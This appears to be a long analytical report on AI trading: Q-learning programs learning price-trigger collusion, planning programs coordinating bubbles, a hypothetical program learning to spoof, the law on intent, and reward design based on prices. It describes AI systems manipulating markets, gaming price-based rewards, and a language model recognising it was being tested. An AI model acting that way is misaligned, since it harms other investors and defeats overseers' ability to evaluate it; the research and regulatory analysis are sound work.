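In each period of the first study, participants trade a new asset that expires when the period ends. Its value $v$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Two speculators learn exactly what $v$ is before they trade. Noise traders buy or sell a random amount $u$ for reasons unrelated to the value. Information-insensitive investors buy when the price $p$ is below 1 and sell when it is above 1, regardless of why it moved. Their demand is $z = -\xi(p-1)$.

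A market maker sees only the total order $y = x_1 + x_2 + u$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the speculators' orders. It sets the price to minimize the expected value of

$$(y+z)^2 + \theta\,(p-v)^2 .$$

The first term penalizes the inventory the market maker has to take on, and the second penalizes getting the price wrong. In the main version $\xi$ is 500 and $\theta$ is 0.1, so inventory matters far more, and the price is about $1 + 0.002\,y$. A speculator's profit is $(v-p)\,x$.

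Suppose the asset turns out to be worth 2. Without noise, the model's formulas give:

| Orders | Price | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 167 (competition) | 1.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Both buy 125 (cartel) | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| First buys 167, second buys 125 | 1.58 | 69.4 | 52.1 |

When the two speculators compete, neither can gain by changing only its own order. As a cartel, they would buy a quarter less and earn an eighth more, but each could gain by buying more than its share.

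Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program received the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. It could choose from 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel's to slightly above the competitive one. It did not receive the other program's orders and could not communicate with it.

### Punishment triggered by prices

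With very little noise, the programs scored about 0.75 on the index used for the pricing programs, where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because a perfect cartel would raise them by just 12.5%.

The score overstates how close the programs came to acting as a cartel. Profits barely change near the cartel's order size, so two programs whose order sizes are halfway between the competitive size and the cartel's score 0.75. By the same formulas, two programs that picked from the 15 sizes at random would score about 0.68, so the score alone doesn't show that the programs had learned to cooperate.

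Dou and colleagues obtained better evidence by removing the previous price from the programs' inputs, which made the score fall to zero. Without that price, the programs could not monitor each other and they competed, so their restraint in the main version depended on having it.

After the programs had finished learning, Dou and colleagues also added unexpected noise orders of various sizes that moved the price against the programs. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's typical order brought no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led both programs to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts. The reaction was much weaker a period later. This is a price-trigger strategy, in which the programs hold back until the price moves suspiciously far and then compete for a while. Economists had described such strategies for human cartels in the 1980s.

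Programs that use a price trigger punish cheating without identifying which program cheated. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more for a single period, it earned more and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. A large enough random order sets off the same reaction even though neither program has cheated.

The punishment was mild. In the theoretical strategy that Dou and colleagues fitted to the programs' behavior, a suspicious price triggers a return to competition about a third of the time, and for at most two periods. If both programs normally trade halfway in the example with a value of 2, one that instead buys the largest permitted amount gains about 1.9 but loses about 2.1 from the expected punishment, so cheating is slightly unprofitable. Dou and colleagues' own tests also suggest that small departures from the learned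 strategies are unprofitable, although those strategies don't meet the strictest definition of an equilibrium.

### How the programs arrive at restraint

Neither program reasons about the other. Dou and colleagues trace the result to the order in which the estimates in the Q-table change.

At first both programs pick order sizes at random. Large orders earn the most against such a rival, so both programs come to assign a high estimated value to aggressive trading. As random exploration fades, they trade aggressively against each other, prices move strongly, and profits fall. Their estimates for aggressive trading then decline, including those for the rare periods that follow a modest price movement.

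The estimates for cautious trading in those calm periods hardly change, because the programs seldom try it. Eventually the estimate for aggressive trading falls below the estimate for caution, and both programs switch. When both trade cautiously, the price again moves only modestly, which returns them to the calm situation where both are cautious, so the estimates for caution rise. After a strong price movement, aggressive trading still has the highest estimate, so the programs still trade aggressively then, and this acts as the punishment.

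All of this requires that each program can infer from the price what the other did. In the main low-noise market, the standard deviation of noise trading was 0.1 units, less than a thousandth of a typical program's order. The price trigger remained the main source of high profits until noise reached around 3 units, or 2% to 3% of a typical order. In a real market, other trading is rarely this small relative to a large fund's orders. The trigger also requires many information-insensitive investors. Without them, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, and the speculators have to trade so cautiously to protect their information that noise dominates the price.

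### Caution learned from bad luck

The programs also earned more than the competitive profit when noise was high, but without punishing each other. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more in this market, the other kept trading as before.

Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how the programs learn. Suppose the asset is again worth 2 and noise trading has a standard deviation of 100. A typical noise order moves the price by 0.2, which changes the profit on an order for 167 units by about 33 and on an order for 125 units by 25. Large orders therefore lose the most when noise traders happen to buy at the same time. After a run of such losses, the program gives large orders a low estimate and stops using them, so the estimate stays too low. The effect of a run of good luck doesn't last, because the program keeps using an order with a high estimate until ordinary results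 bring the estimate down.

Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity" and the price trigger collusion through "artificial intelligence". The remedy for the first is better learning. A Q-learning program's learning rate is also the rate at which it forgets, and a program with a lower rate averages over more experience, so bad luck misleads it less. In the March 2025 version of the study, Dou and colleagues gave the two programs different rates in the high-noise market:

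| Forgetting rates of the two programs | First program's score | Second program's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

When both programs learn carefully, most of the extra profit disappears. Each owner does at least as well with the more careful program, whatever the other uses, so competition between firms over software should gradually eliminate this kind of collusion. Dou and colleagues expect the opposite. They let programs learn their own forgetting rates and found that the programs could settle on high rates that kept both of them crude and profitable. But a firm that compares software before buying it may still choose the more careful program.

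The score of 0.7 at the standard rate of 0.01 is also about what random choices would earn, so it may be due as much to programs settling on more or less arbitrary order sizes as to a systematic preference for caution. The score of 0.8 at higher rates is somewhat better evidence of the bias.

### What happens to prices, and who pays

Collusion of this kind distorts prices because the programs trade too little on what they know, so prices reflect less of their information. When the asset is worth 2, competition moves the price from 1 to 1.67, while programs that trade an amount halfway between the competitive and cartel levels move it only to 1.58.

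Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' total order divided by the variance of noise trading. They measure liquidity by how little the market maker's inventory changes when noise traders buy one more unit. Applying these definitions to the low-noise market gives:

| | Competition | Halfway (score 0.75) | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between price and value, when the value is 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
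| Price informativeness, relative to competition | 100% | 77% | 56% |
| Liquidity, relative to competition | 100% | 70% | 50% |

The fall in liquidity is less serious than it looks because other investors absorb almost everything in this market. The market maker takes on about two ten-millionths of each extra unit under competition and four ten-millionths under a cartel, and an order's effect on the price stays at about 0.002 a unit throughout. The loss of information in prices is the more meaningful result.

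The programs' profits come from different people depending on the market. Dou and colleagues report these average results per period, with the market maker close to breaking even in every case:

| Noise ($\sigma_u$) | Insensitive investors ($\xi$) | Each program | Insensitive investors, total | Noise traders, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | 500 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
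| 250 | 500 | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Collusion accounts for only a small part of these losses. In the first market, two competing speculators would earn about 49 each, so the other investors would lose about 98 of the 108 even without collusion, because they are trading against better-informed traders.

Price-trigger collusion generally weakens when there are more speculators or when the programs give less weight to future profits. That weight makes little difference to collusion that comes from biased learning, which doesn't depend on a threat of later punishment. An investigator who could rerun the programs might be able to tell the two apart by varying that weight.

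### Programs that plan a bubble

The second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), describes a more familiar kind of manipulation. Its market has investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against mispricing, and a few informed speculators. The speculators learned to buy together until the price exceeded the asset's value, then sell together to the investors who had followed the trend. They could also do the reverse and push a price too low.

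*AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, Portugal, describes a typical sequence. Good news raises the asset's true value. The programs buy more than the news justifies, trend followers amplify the price rise, and the programs then sell their holdings as the price falls back to the new value. Ordinary Q-learning programs in the same market did not do this. Goldstein calls them "reactive" because they only adjust to what has already happened.

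A planning program can also predict how its present actions will change the conditions it faces later. In ordinary Q-learning, credit for a later profit moves back only one step at a time. If a purchase pays off ten steps later, the program has to go through the sequence about ten times before the profit affects the purchase's estimated value. It is unlikely to repeat a costly sequence that often by chance. A program that can predict the next ten steps can compare whole sequences before trying any of them.

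Programs can also learn such a scheme without planning. The programs that learned to pump and dump alone were selected on the profit of a complete trading history, which, like planning, avoids having to pass credit back from later profits to earlier trades. But they faced no arbitrageurs or other informed speculators, whereas the planning study included a rival that could have spoiled the scheme by selling early and instead learned to take part in it.

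Dou identifies two reasons why this cooperation is hard to sustain. The first is that each speculator is tempted to break the plan once it has worked. Suppose two speculators have pushed an asset worth 100 up to 110. Each holds 100 units, and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05. If they sell at the same pace, both receive an average of 105 per unit. If one sells everything first, it receives an average of 107.50 and the other receives 102.50. Each therefore wants to sell before the other, and a speculator who expects this may not want to buy at all.

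The second difficulty is that punishment is weak when no large bubble forms. A speculator can hurt a disloyal partner by selling into a large bubble while the partner still holds the asset. But if the partner sold early enough to keep the price near the asset's true value, there is little bubble to burst. Returning to competition may also cost the partner little compared with the profit from selling first.

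The programs overcame both problems with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which make cooperation depend on the path of prices. Goldstein compares these rules to the triggers in the first study but says bubbles require something more complex. The programs settled on bubbles when trend following was strong. When it is weaker, a speculator who pushes the price up has fewer buyers.

This is learned manipulation in a simulation, the third of the four grades of evidence. The designers supplied a market with exploitable trend followers and programs that could plan, but the programs learned the joint scheme on their own. Comparing the group with a single planning program in the same market would show how much cooperation adds. If one program creates nearly as large a bubble by itself, the threat comes mainly from planning and trend followers. If only a group can do it, regulators would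 also need to examine how programs from different firms react to one another.

### Is it just how markets work?

Soon after the first study appeared, Aaron Brown objected to its use of the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages. Brown argues that collusion means a secret agreement, yet by the study's own account its programs had no agreement, communication or intent.

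The disagreement is partly about what "collusion" means. Dou and colleagues define it by behavior, as traders earning more than they would in competition when each could gain for one period by trading more, at the others' expense. That definition covers both programs that punish cheating and programs that are bad at learning. Calvano and colleagues would call only the first kind collusion, and Brown's complaint applies most strongly to the second. Two programs that trade cautiously and never react to each other are not cooperating in any ordinary sense, even if each profits from the other's caution.

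The price-trigger programs are harder to explain as normal market behavior. Informed traders always hold back to some extent, since trading too much gives their information away, and the competitive benchmark already includes that caution. The programs held back more than the benchmark, which makes prices less informative whatever the behavior is called. They stopped doing so when they could no longer see the previous price, and they reacted to suspicious price movements.

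### Training time and changing markets

Hao Yang, a finance researcher who discussed the study at a workshop, questioned how far it applies to actual trading. In slides that share the study's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang asked whether traders really train programs for so long and whether they have enough data to do so. The market also changes from one episode to the next.

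Dou and colleagues stopped a run only after the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second during US trading hours, that is about 3 to 8,500 years. The rules of the simulated market stayed fixed throughout. Profits may rise well before the strategies stop changing, as they did for the pricing programs, but a real market could still change many times before profits rise.

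Dou and colleagues reply that nobody would train such programs from scratch in a live market, and that hedge funds often train reinforcement learning programs in simulated markets before using them. Simulated training answers the worry about time, but two funds that train separately would each learn to cooperate with a simulated rival, and pricing programs lost most of their collusive profit when they met an unfamiliar partner. This problem would be smaller if both funds used similar software from the same supplier, a possibility Dou and colleagues raise.

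Yang also asks whether programs that behave as economic theory predicts have "learned" its principles. The answer matters for predicting what a program will do next, though not for today's prices, since a trigger works whether or not the program understands it. A person who understands why punishment works can adapt it to a new market, but a program's table of estimates may contain nothing useful about conditions the program has never encountered.

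Yang finds the bias towards caution more convincing, because other Q-learning experiments show it too. In one of them, the bias kept market makers from undercutting each other, which harmed other investors. In Yang's own experiment, it led speculators to attack a currency less often, which prevented crises and so protected the financial system.

### What a simulation can establish

Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents avoid a common weakness of experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it. AI agents "do not know the difference between the two", so Goldstein considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets.

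 In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) made the weaker claim that such experiments are "less subject" to this concern.

The weaker claim is right for Q-learning, because a table of estimates has no entry for being watched and so the program can't behave better when it is observed. But an experiment can also mislead because the laboratory differs from the world. Q-learning programs are especially prone to this problem because everything they learn comes from the market they trained in. In the first study, a change in noise replaced one kind of collusion with another, and a change in the forgetting rate removed most of the profit.

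Some other features of the simulated market probably help the programs cooperate. Both speculators know the asset's value exactly, so an unusually strong price movement can only come from noise or cheating. Real funds have different information, so a strong movement may mean that a rival has learned something new. A fund that punished every such movement would often punish honest trading. Real traders also can't be sure that the rules will stay the same for a rival's next 20 million decisions.

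Goldstein's stronger claim fails for advanced language models because they can recognize that they are being tested, as Claude Fable 5 did in Andon Labs' business simulations. Experiments on such models are therefore still open to the doubt that Goldstein hoped to avoid.

### Language models as traders

Language models may also fail to coordinate where Q-learning programs succeed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund early. Early withdrawals make sense when economic conditions are bad but put needless stress on the fund when conditions are good. The researchers measure fragility by counting the early withdrawals made in good conditions. Each investor's best choice depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

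The Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too often when the fund might default. The language models' decisions fit the structure of the problem better but were less consistent with one another. According to the ECB, as economic conditions improved, more of the models expected others to stay invested, so withdrawals fell. But when two beliefs about what the others would do were equally reasonable, the models had no common rule for choosing between them, and their decisions became hard to predict. The ECB suggests that private, imperfect information about the economy could help each model settle on one belief.

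Disagreement of this kind would make a planned bubble difficult, because a speculator who expects an earlier peak than the others will sell too soon. Yet the language models that set prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment kept them high together. Those models saw each other's prices each period, which gave them a shared history to coordinate on. Language models that trade repeatedly in one market might use its past prices in the same way.

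Trading models could also create a bubble without coordinating. A model may predict that a rising price will keep rising, and buy. If many models do this, their purchases make the prediction correct for a time, and the price can climb far above the asset's value even though none of them has a strategy of selling at the top.

Prices might move as they did in the planning study, but the profits would differ. Programs that plan a bubble make money from trend followers by selling before they do. Models that extrapolate are the trend followers, and many would still be holding the asset when the price fell. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking who sold before the peak, and by repeating the simulation without any trend followers to exploit. A market with both kinds of AI trader would be riskier than either experiment suggests, because language models that extrapolate would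 be the buyers that the planning programs need.

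## What the law must prove and what the enforcement record can show

A regulator usually can't punish someone for manipulation just by proving that their orders misled other traders. Depending on the country and the market, it may also have to prove what someone intended or should have noticed. This was not a serious obstacle in Michael Coscia's case, because he had hired a programmer to write software that placed decoy orders, but it would be if a program had learned to spoof by itself.

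A hypothetical market maker trains a program to maximize profit minus a penalty for holding inventory. Nobody at the firm mentions false orders. After some months of live trading, the program regularly places large buy orders before it sells and cancels them afterwards. Other traders react to the orders and lose money, and the firm's staff haven't noticed.

### One program under several laws

The US law against spoofing, which covers futures and similar contracts, prohibits bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The CFTC said in 2013 that a violation requires more than recklessness. A criminal conviction requires a knowing violation. The imaginary firm probably hasn't broken this law. A firm is liable for what its employees do at work, but here no employee intended to place a false order, and the program isn't a person whose intent the law recognizes.

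It would make little difference if the designers had given every order a time limit and so knew that most would be cancelled. When it upheld Coscia's conviction, the Seventh Circuit distinguished orders that a trader will cancel if something happens later from orders that the trader never wants filled. An order that expires after five seconds is lawful if the trader wants it filled before then.

US law also prohibits manipulation more generally. Under the traditional test for manipulating a futures price, the CFTC must show that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader caused and specifically intended the artificial price. A newer rule against fraudulent manipulation requires only recklessness, which means ignoring a danger that was known, or so obvious that the person must have known about it. Most US courts also accept recklessness under the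 anti-fraud rule for shares, which the SEC used against Athena.

An order can break the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply or demand, or to fix a price at an abnormal or artificial level (Azzutti, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*). The administrative offence doesn't require intent, but the separate criminal offence does. The abnormal price doesn't have to last for any minimum time, which matters for programs that act within milliseconds. Britain kept almost the same civil rules when it left the EU. Its Court of Appeal had already ruled in 2010, under an earlier law, that market abuse does not require a manipulative purpose.

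The table gives a plausible reading of how each law would apply to the imaginary firm. The last column covers the case where a compliance officer has seen the pattern and the firm has left the program running.

| Law | Required state of mind | Liable before anyone notices? | Liable after ignoring a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel | Probably not | Possibly |
| US ban on manipulating futures prices | Specific intent | Probably not | Possibly |
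| US rules against fraudulent manipulation | Intent or recklessness | Only if the danger was obvious | Probably |
| EU and UK civil rules | None | Probably | Probably |
| EU criminal rules | Intent | Probably not | Possibly |

### When is a signal false?

The European test is harder to apply to learned manipulation than it looks, because deciding whether an order gives a "false" signal usually requires knowing its purpose. Honest market makers cancel most of their orders, and other traders learn something about demand from each one. Anyone could have traded with the imaginary firm's large buy orders while they were on the book, so the orders were misleading only if the firm didn't want to buy. Azzutti writes that telling manipulation from legitimate trading typically requires assessing the motives behind the trades, even though the legal definition leaves motives out.

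A learning program's expected reward can substitute for a motive. Under García Arenas's definition, described earlier, a program is spoofing if it expects a higher future reward when its large order doesn't fill. An investigator with a copy of the program could look up this estimate or test it in a simulator. If the program consistently does better when nobody accepts its offers, those offers are false in much the same sense as Coscia's, whatever its owners intended. No law yet defines a false signal this way, and the test result would depend on how well the simulator represents the market.

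### Does the law have a gap?

Several legal scholars think existing law is inadequate for such programs. *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti and Stiehl, 2021) argues that legal concepts such as intent and causation can fail when a program is autonomous and too opaque for its owners to understand. Azzutti and Stiehl worry about programs that discover old or new forms of market abuse without being instructed to. Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* makes the same point about law in general, which developed around human conduct.

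*The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, a follow-up by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, extends the argument to negligence. A firm is negligent if it fails to prevent harm it could reasonably have foreseen, but a program may use a strategy no human trader would think of, faster than anyone can follow. Many people design, train, run and maintain a trading system, so a regulator would also have to work out what each of them contributed.

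One reply is that each new experiment makes the danger easier to foresee and ignorance a weaker excuse. A firm that rewards a program for profit, trains it in a simulator where large orders shift the balance of the order book, and never checks for spoofing is ignoring a problem that researchers have described since at least 2015. Still, recklessness is a demanding standard, and a judge might reasonably doubt that a result from a simulated exchange made the danger obvious for a different program on a real exchange.

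Regulators can enforce supervision duties without proving intent. EU law requires firms to have controls that prevent their trading systems from being used for market abuse, and a US rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have risk controls. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million under the US rule after faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The British fines for Citigroup's mistaken order were also for weak controls.

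These duties also weaken the argument from opacity. Azzutti and Stiehl themselves note that trading algorithms must, at least on paper, behave in predictable, controllable and explainable ways. A firm that can't explain what its program is doing may therefore already be breaking the rules. Azzutti and colleagues reply that, in practice, firms mostly assess their own systems and supervisors don't know how those systems work inside. They also cite a dissenting view from finance that concern about black boxes is misplaced when professionals build the trading algorithms.

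Another option is strict liability, under which the firm pays for the harm its program causes even if nobody was at fault. The case for it is that the firm chose the reward and the training, kept the profits, and is in the best position to test the program. Bathaee opposes strict liability because it could discourage innovation and keep smaller firms out. He prefers a sliding scale, on which the less a person supervises or understands a program, the less a claimant has to prove about that person's intent. Azzutti's *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime* (2022) proposes several layers of liability, a definition of manipulation based on harm, and rewards for private "bounty-hunters" who find it.

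Whatever the standard, the penalty has to account for undetected cases. If regulators catch one manipulative program in ten and take back only its profits, firms keep on average nine tenths of the profits from manipulation. The fine would have to be about ten times the profit to remove the incentive, and a fine that large is hard to justify against a firm that was not careless.

Courts can also look for intent in the person who wrote the program. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined a programmer's knowledge to decide what one side knew in a contract dispute over programs that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. But those programs followed fixed rules. The programmer of a learning system might know the reward and the training method without knowing that the program spoofs.

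Insider trading law raises a similar problem because it depends on what a trader knows. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that if an AI system receives inside information as input, the law should treat its user as having that information. EU law then presumes that the user traded on it. A similar presumption for manipulation could require a firm to show an honest reason for a pattern of cancelled orders. The post also points out that, under such a presumption, it may be virtually impossible to reconstruct an opaque system's decision and prove innocence.

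The gap is therefore widest in criminal law and under the American ban on spoofing. It is much narrower for European civil penalties and supervision failures, where the main difficulty is finding and proving the manipulation.

### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law has a larger gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. EU law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", which also involves some contact between the firms. Sellers are allowed to watch each other's prices and adapt to them. Suppose the imaginary market maker were instead a shop whose pricing program had learned to punish a rival's price cuts, as in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. The shop and its rival could both keep the extra profit, because neither would have agreed to anything.

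The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain kinds of pricing program, even when sellers have not agreed with each other to use them. An investigator could force a price cut in a copy of the market and see whether the other program retaliates, as Calvano and colleagues did. But ordinary competitors also cut their prices when a rival does, so a ban would have to distinguish temporary punishment from honest price matching. A mistake could discourage sellers from competing.

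In the best-known American case about pricing software, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, in August 2024. They alleged that landlords shared confidential lease information with RealPage, which used it to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. The case did not need a new legal theory because it involved landlords giving their data to the same company. The government later added several large landlords to the case.

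RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage can train its models on that data only if it is at least 12 months old. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions, and accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms restrict the flow of information between competitors, but they wouldn't stop separate programs from learning to keep prices high by watching public prices.

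California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes somewhat further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers.

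AB 325 might therefore apply to two shops that use the same language model to set prices in response to each other, but only if there was also a conspiracy or coercion. Two shops with different programs would fall outside the new provisions. A New York law in force since December 2025 comes closer to prohibiting the tool itself, though only for rented homes. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from several landlords.

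Trading programs that act together could still break the market abuse rules. In Europe, the bubbles that planning programs created in Dou's simulation may count as fixing a price at an artificial level, even without an agreement. The simpler programs in the study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji only traded less than competitors would have, and it's hard to see how a smaller order gives a false signal.

### Where the evidence in past cases came from

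The cases against people who used programs to manipulate markets rest mostly on what those people wrote and said. Coscia's programmer testified about the instructions Coscia gave him, Athena's staff discussed their aims in emails, and Navinder Sarao told a software company what he wanted. Trading data also helped, but the instructions showed that a person had wanted the trading patterns it contained.

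Even a written program may not be enough to prove intent. US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software at Sarao's request, with helping Sarao to spoof. In 2019 the judge threw out the conspiracy charge. On the other charges, the jury had to decide whether Thakkar knew what the software was for. The jurors could not agree on a verdict, and prosecutors dropped the case.

A learned strategy leaves even less of this evidence. Nobody has to describe it in an email, and the source code may contain only a profit formula and a standard learning rule. The manipulation is in the numbers the program has learned. The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT would have given it easier access to traders' source code, but the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020. To examine a learned strategy, investigators would also need saved copies of the trained program, its reward and its training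 environment. They could then rerun the program with and without a particular order, which is impossible with a human trader. According to Azzutti and colleagues, current rules require firms to keep their trading history but cover little of the technology behind it.

The enforcement record therefore overrepresents programmed manipulation, whatever the real mix is. Suppose 100 trading programs manipulate markets, and half were programmed to do so while the other half learned to. If investigators can prove manipulation in 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, they will win about ten cases against programmed manipulation and probably none against learned manipulation.

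Convictions show that certain manipulation methods work in real markets and that people use programs to carry them out, but not how likely a program with a profit goal is to start manipulating. Programs that trade lawfully don't produce court cases, and nobody publishes a count of them. Ten convictions among 200 profit-seeking programs would be a much higher rate than ten among 200,000.

As of early December 2026, no publicly known enforcement case has involved a manipulative strategy that a program learned unprompted. This is only weak evidence that such strategies are rare, because regulators would struggle to recognize one. They might also settle the case as a failure of supervision, and the public order might not explain where the strategy came from.

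### How many learning programs trade live

The absence of cases would be stronger evidence if many learning programs were trading, and some have been for years. JPMorgan Chase began using a program called LOXM to carry out share trades in Europe in 2017, and Royal Bank of Canada introduced one called Aiden in 2020. Both banks said their programs used reinforcement learning. These programs carry out orders that clients have already decided on, and are meant to get a good price compared with a benchmark. This job is narrower than seeking profit, although a false order could still make a purchase cheaper.

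Industry accounts describe more independent systems as uncommon. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body that writes standards for wholesale markets, reviewed current practice in *AI in Trading* (2026) and considers the use of more advanced AI in these markets to be at a relatively early stage. Lambert's *AI in Markets* (2026) summarizes the review as finding that AI has become embedded in trading firms' processes but does not yet operate autonomously where it deals with the market. In November, traders told St. Clair (*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, 2026) that they expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

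These accounts come largely from the industry, and trading firms have good reason to keep their best methods secret. They also focus on autonomy, which is different from learning. A program that can only place and cancel orders has very little autonomy, but it can still learn to spoof. *AI in Capital Markets*, by the Dutch financial regulator AFM, lists AI agents and harm from self-learning trading algorithms as separate risks.

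Ordinary investors got access to AI agents faster than the professionals' caution might suggest. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that the broker Public introduced its agents on March 31, 2026, Robinhood let customers connect an AI agent to a trading account on May 27, and Coinbase and SoFi followed in June. Robinhood calls the connected agents third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them.

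Such an agent is usually a language model that follows its owner's instructions, not a program that trades millions of times to learn what makes money. One small account has little power over prices. The square-root formula measured in Tokyo implies that a $10,000 order in a share with $1 billion of daily trading moves the price by about 0.3% of a typical day's movement. If 10,000 agents built on the same model placed that order on the same day, the figure would be about 27%. The formula describes large orders from single traders, so the second figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why similar agents matter more than any one of them. In a thinly traded share or token, a single agent could move the price alone.

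On June 23, 2026, a group of US House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about these products. They asked about the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026). They also raised the risk that agents trained on similar data would all make the same trades. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) adds that they asked whether existing securities laws were sufficient or Congress needed to act.

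The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply two weeks after that date. Responsibility becomes a practical question if a customer tells an agent to grow an account and it starts placing false orders. The customer didn't ask for those orders, the broker disclaims supervision, and the developer may never see the trades.

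### Breeden's call for new rules

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, addressed the same problem a week after the lawmakers' letter in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. She said more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed, and warned that agents' objectives could drift away from their original goals or from public policy. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called the speech a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

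Breeden's speech was mainly about financial stability rather than manipulation, and it did not propose a specific rule. Breeden acknowledged that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. The point about human approval still applies directly to the imaginary market maker. Its program may place thousands of orders an hour, each lawful when seen alone. A person who approved them one by one could easily miss the pattern that makes them manipulative.

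## Giving AI systems goals stated in market prices

A supervisor who can't recognize manipulation by checking orders one at a time can instead choose a reward that gives the program less to gain from manipulating the market. A goal stated in prices can be based on cash the program has earned, on holdings valued at a quoted price, or on a price itself, such as a share price, a token price or the odds in a betting market. These goals differ in how much the program can gain by moving the price and in who loses when it does.

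### Cash, holdings and prices as targets

Let $p_t^0$ be the price at time $t$ if the program had done nothing, and $\Delta_t$ the change that its own actions cause, so that the actual price is $p_t^0+\Delta_t$. If the program buys $v_t$ units at time $t$ (negative for a sale) and ends with no holding, its cash profit is

$$R_{\text{cash}} = -\sum_t v_t\,p_t^0 \;-\; \sum_t v_t\,\Delta_t .$$

The first sum is the direct part, which the program can increase by predicting prices well. The second comes from the program's own effect on the price. Suppose a program buys 100 units and later sells them, and that without its trades the price would have been 50 at the purchase and 52 at the sale. The direct part is 200. If its trades raise the purchase price by 0.20 a unit and lower the sale price by 0.20, the second part is −40. This part is usually negative for an ordinary trader, so a cash goal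 normally discourages moving the price. But if the purchase also attracts trend followers who raise the price by 1 before the sale, the second part becomes +60.

Now suppose the program still holds $Q$ units at the end, including any it started with, and the reward values them at the last price:

$$R_{\text{holdings}} = \Big(Q\,p_T^0-\sum_t v_t\,p_t^0\Big) + \Big(Q\,\Delta_T-\sum_t v_t\,\Delta_t\Big).$$

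The new term $Q\,\Delta_T$ is large when the program's holdings are much larger than the trades needed to move the price, as in the earlier closing-price example and at Mango Markets.

When the price itself is the target, the reward is

$$R_{\text{target}} = \big(w\,p_T^0 - c\big) + w\,\Delta_T ,$$

where $w$ is the reward per unit of price and $c$ is whatever the program has to pay for its actions. The program can't change $p_T^0$, so the only way to earn more from the price is to move it. The incentive is strongest when $w$ is high, few people trade the asset, and someone else bears the cost.

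The owner may want some of that movement. An AI system that manages a company can raise the share price by cutting waste, which makes the company more valuable, or by hiding a loss, which doesn't. Both raise $\Delta_T$, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

### Goodhart's law and causal paths

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A share price is informative because investors try to work out what the company is worth. It becomes less informative if someone who can move it is rewarded based on its level.

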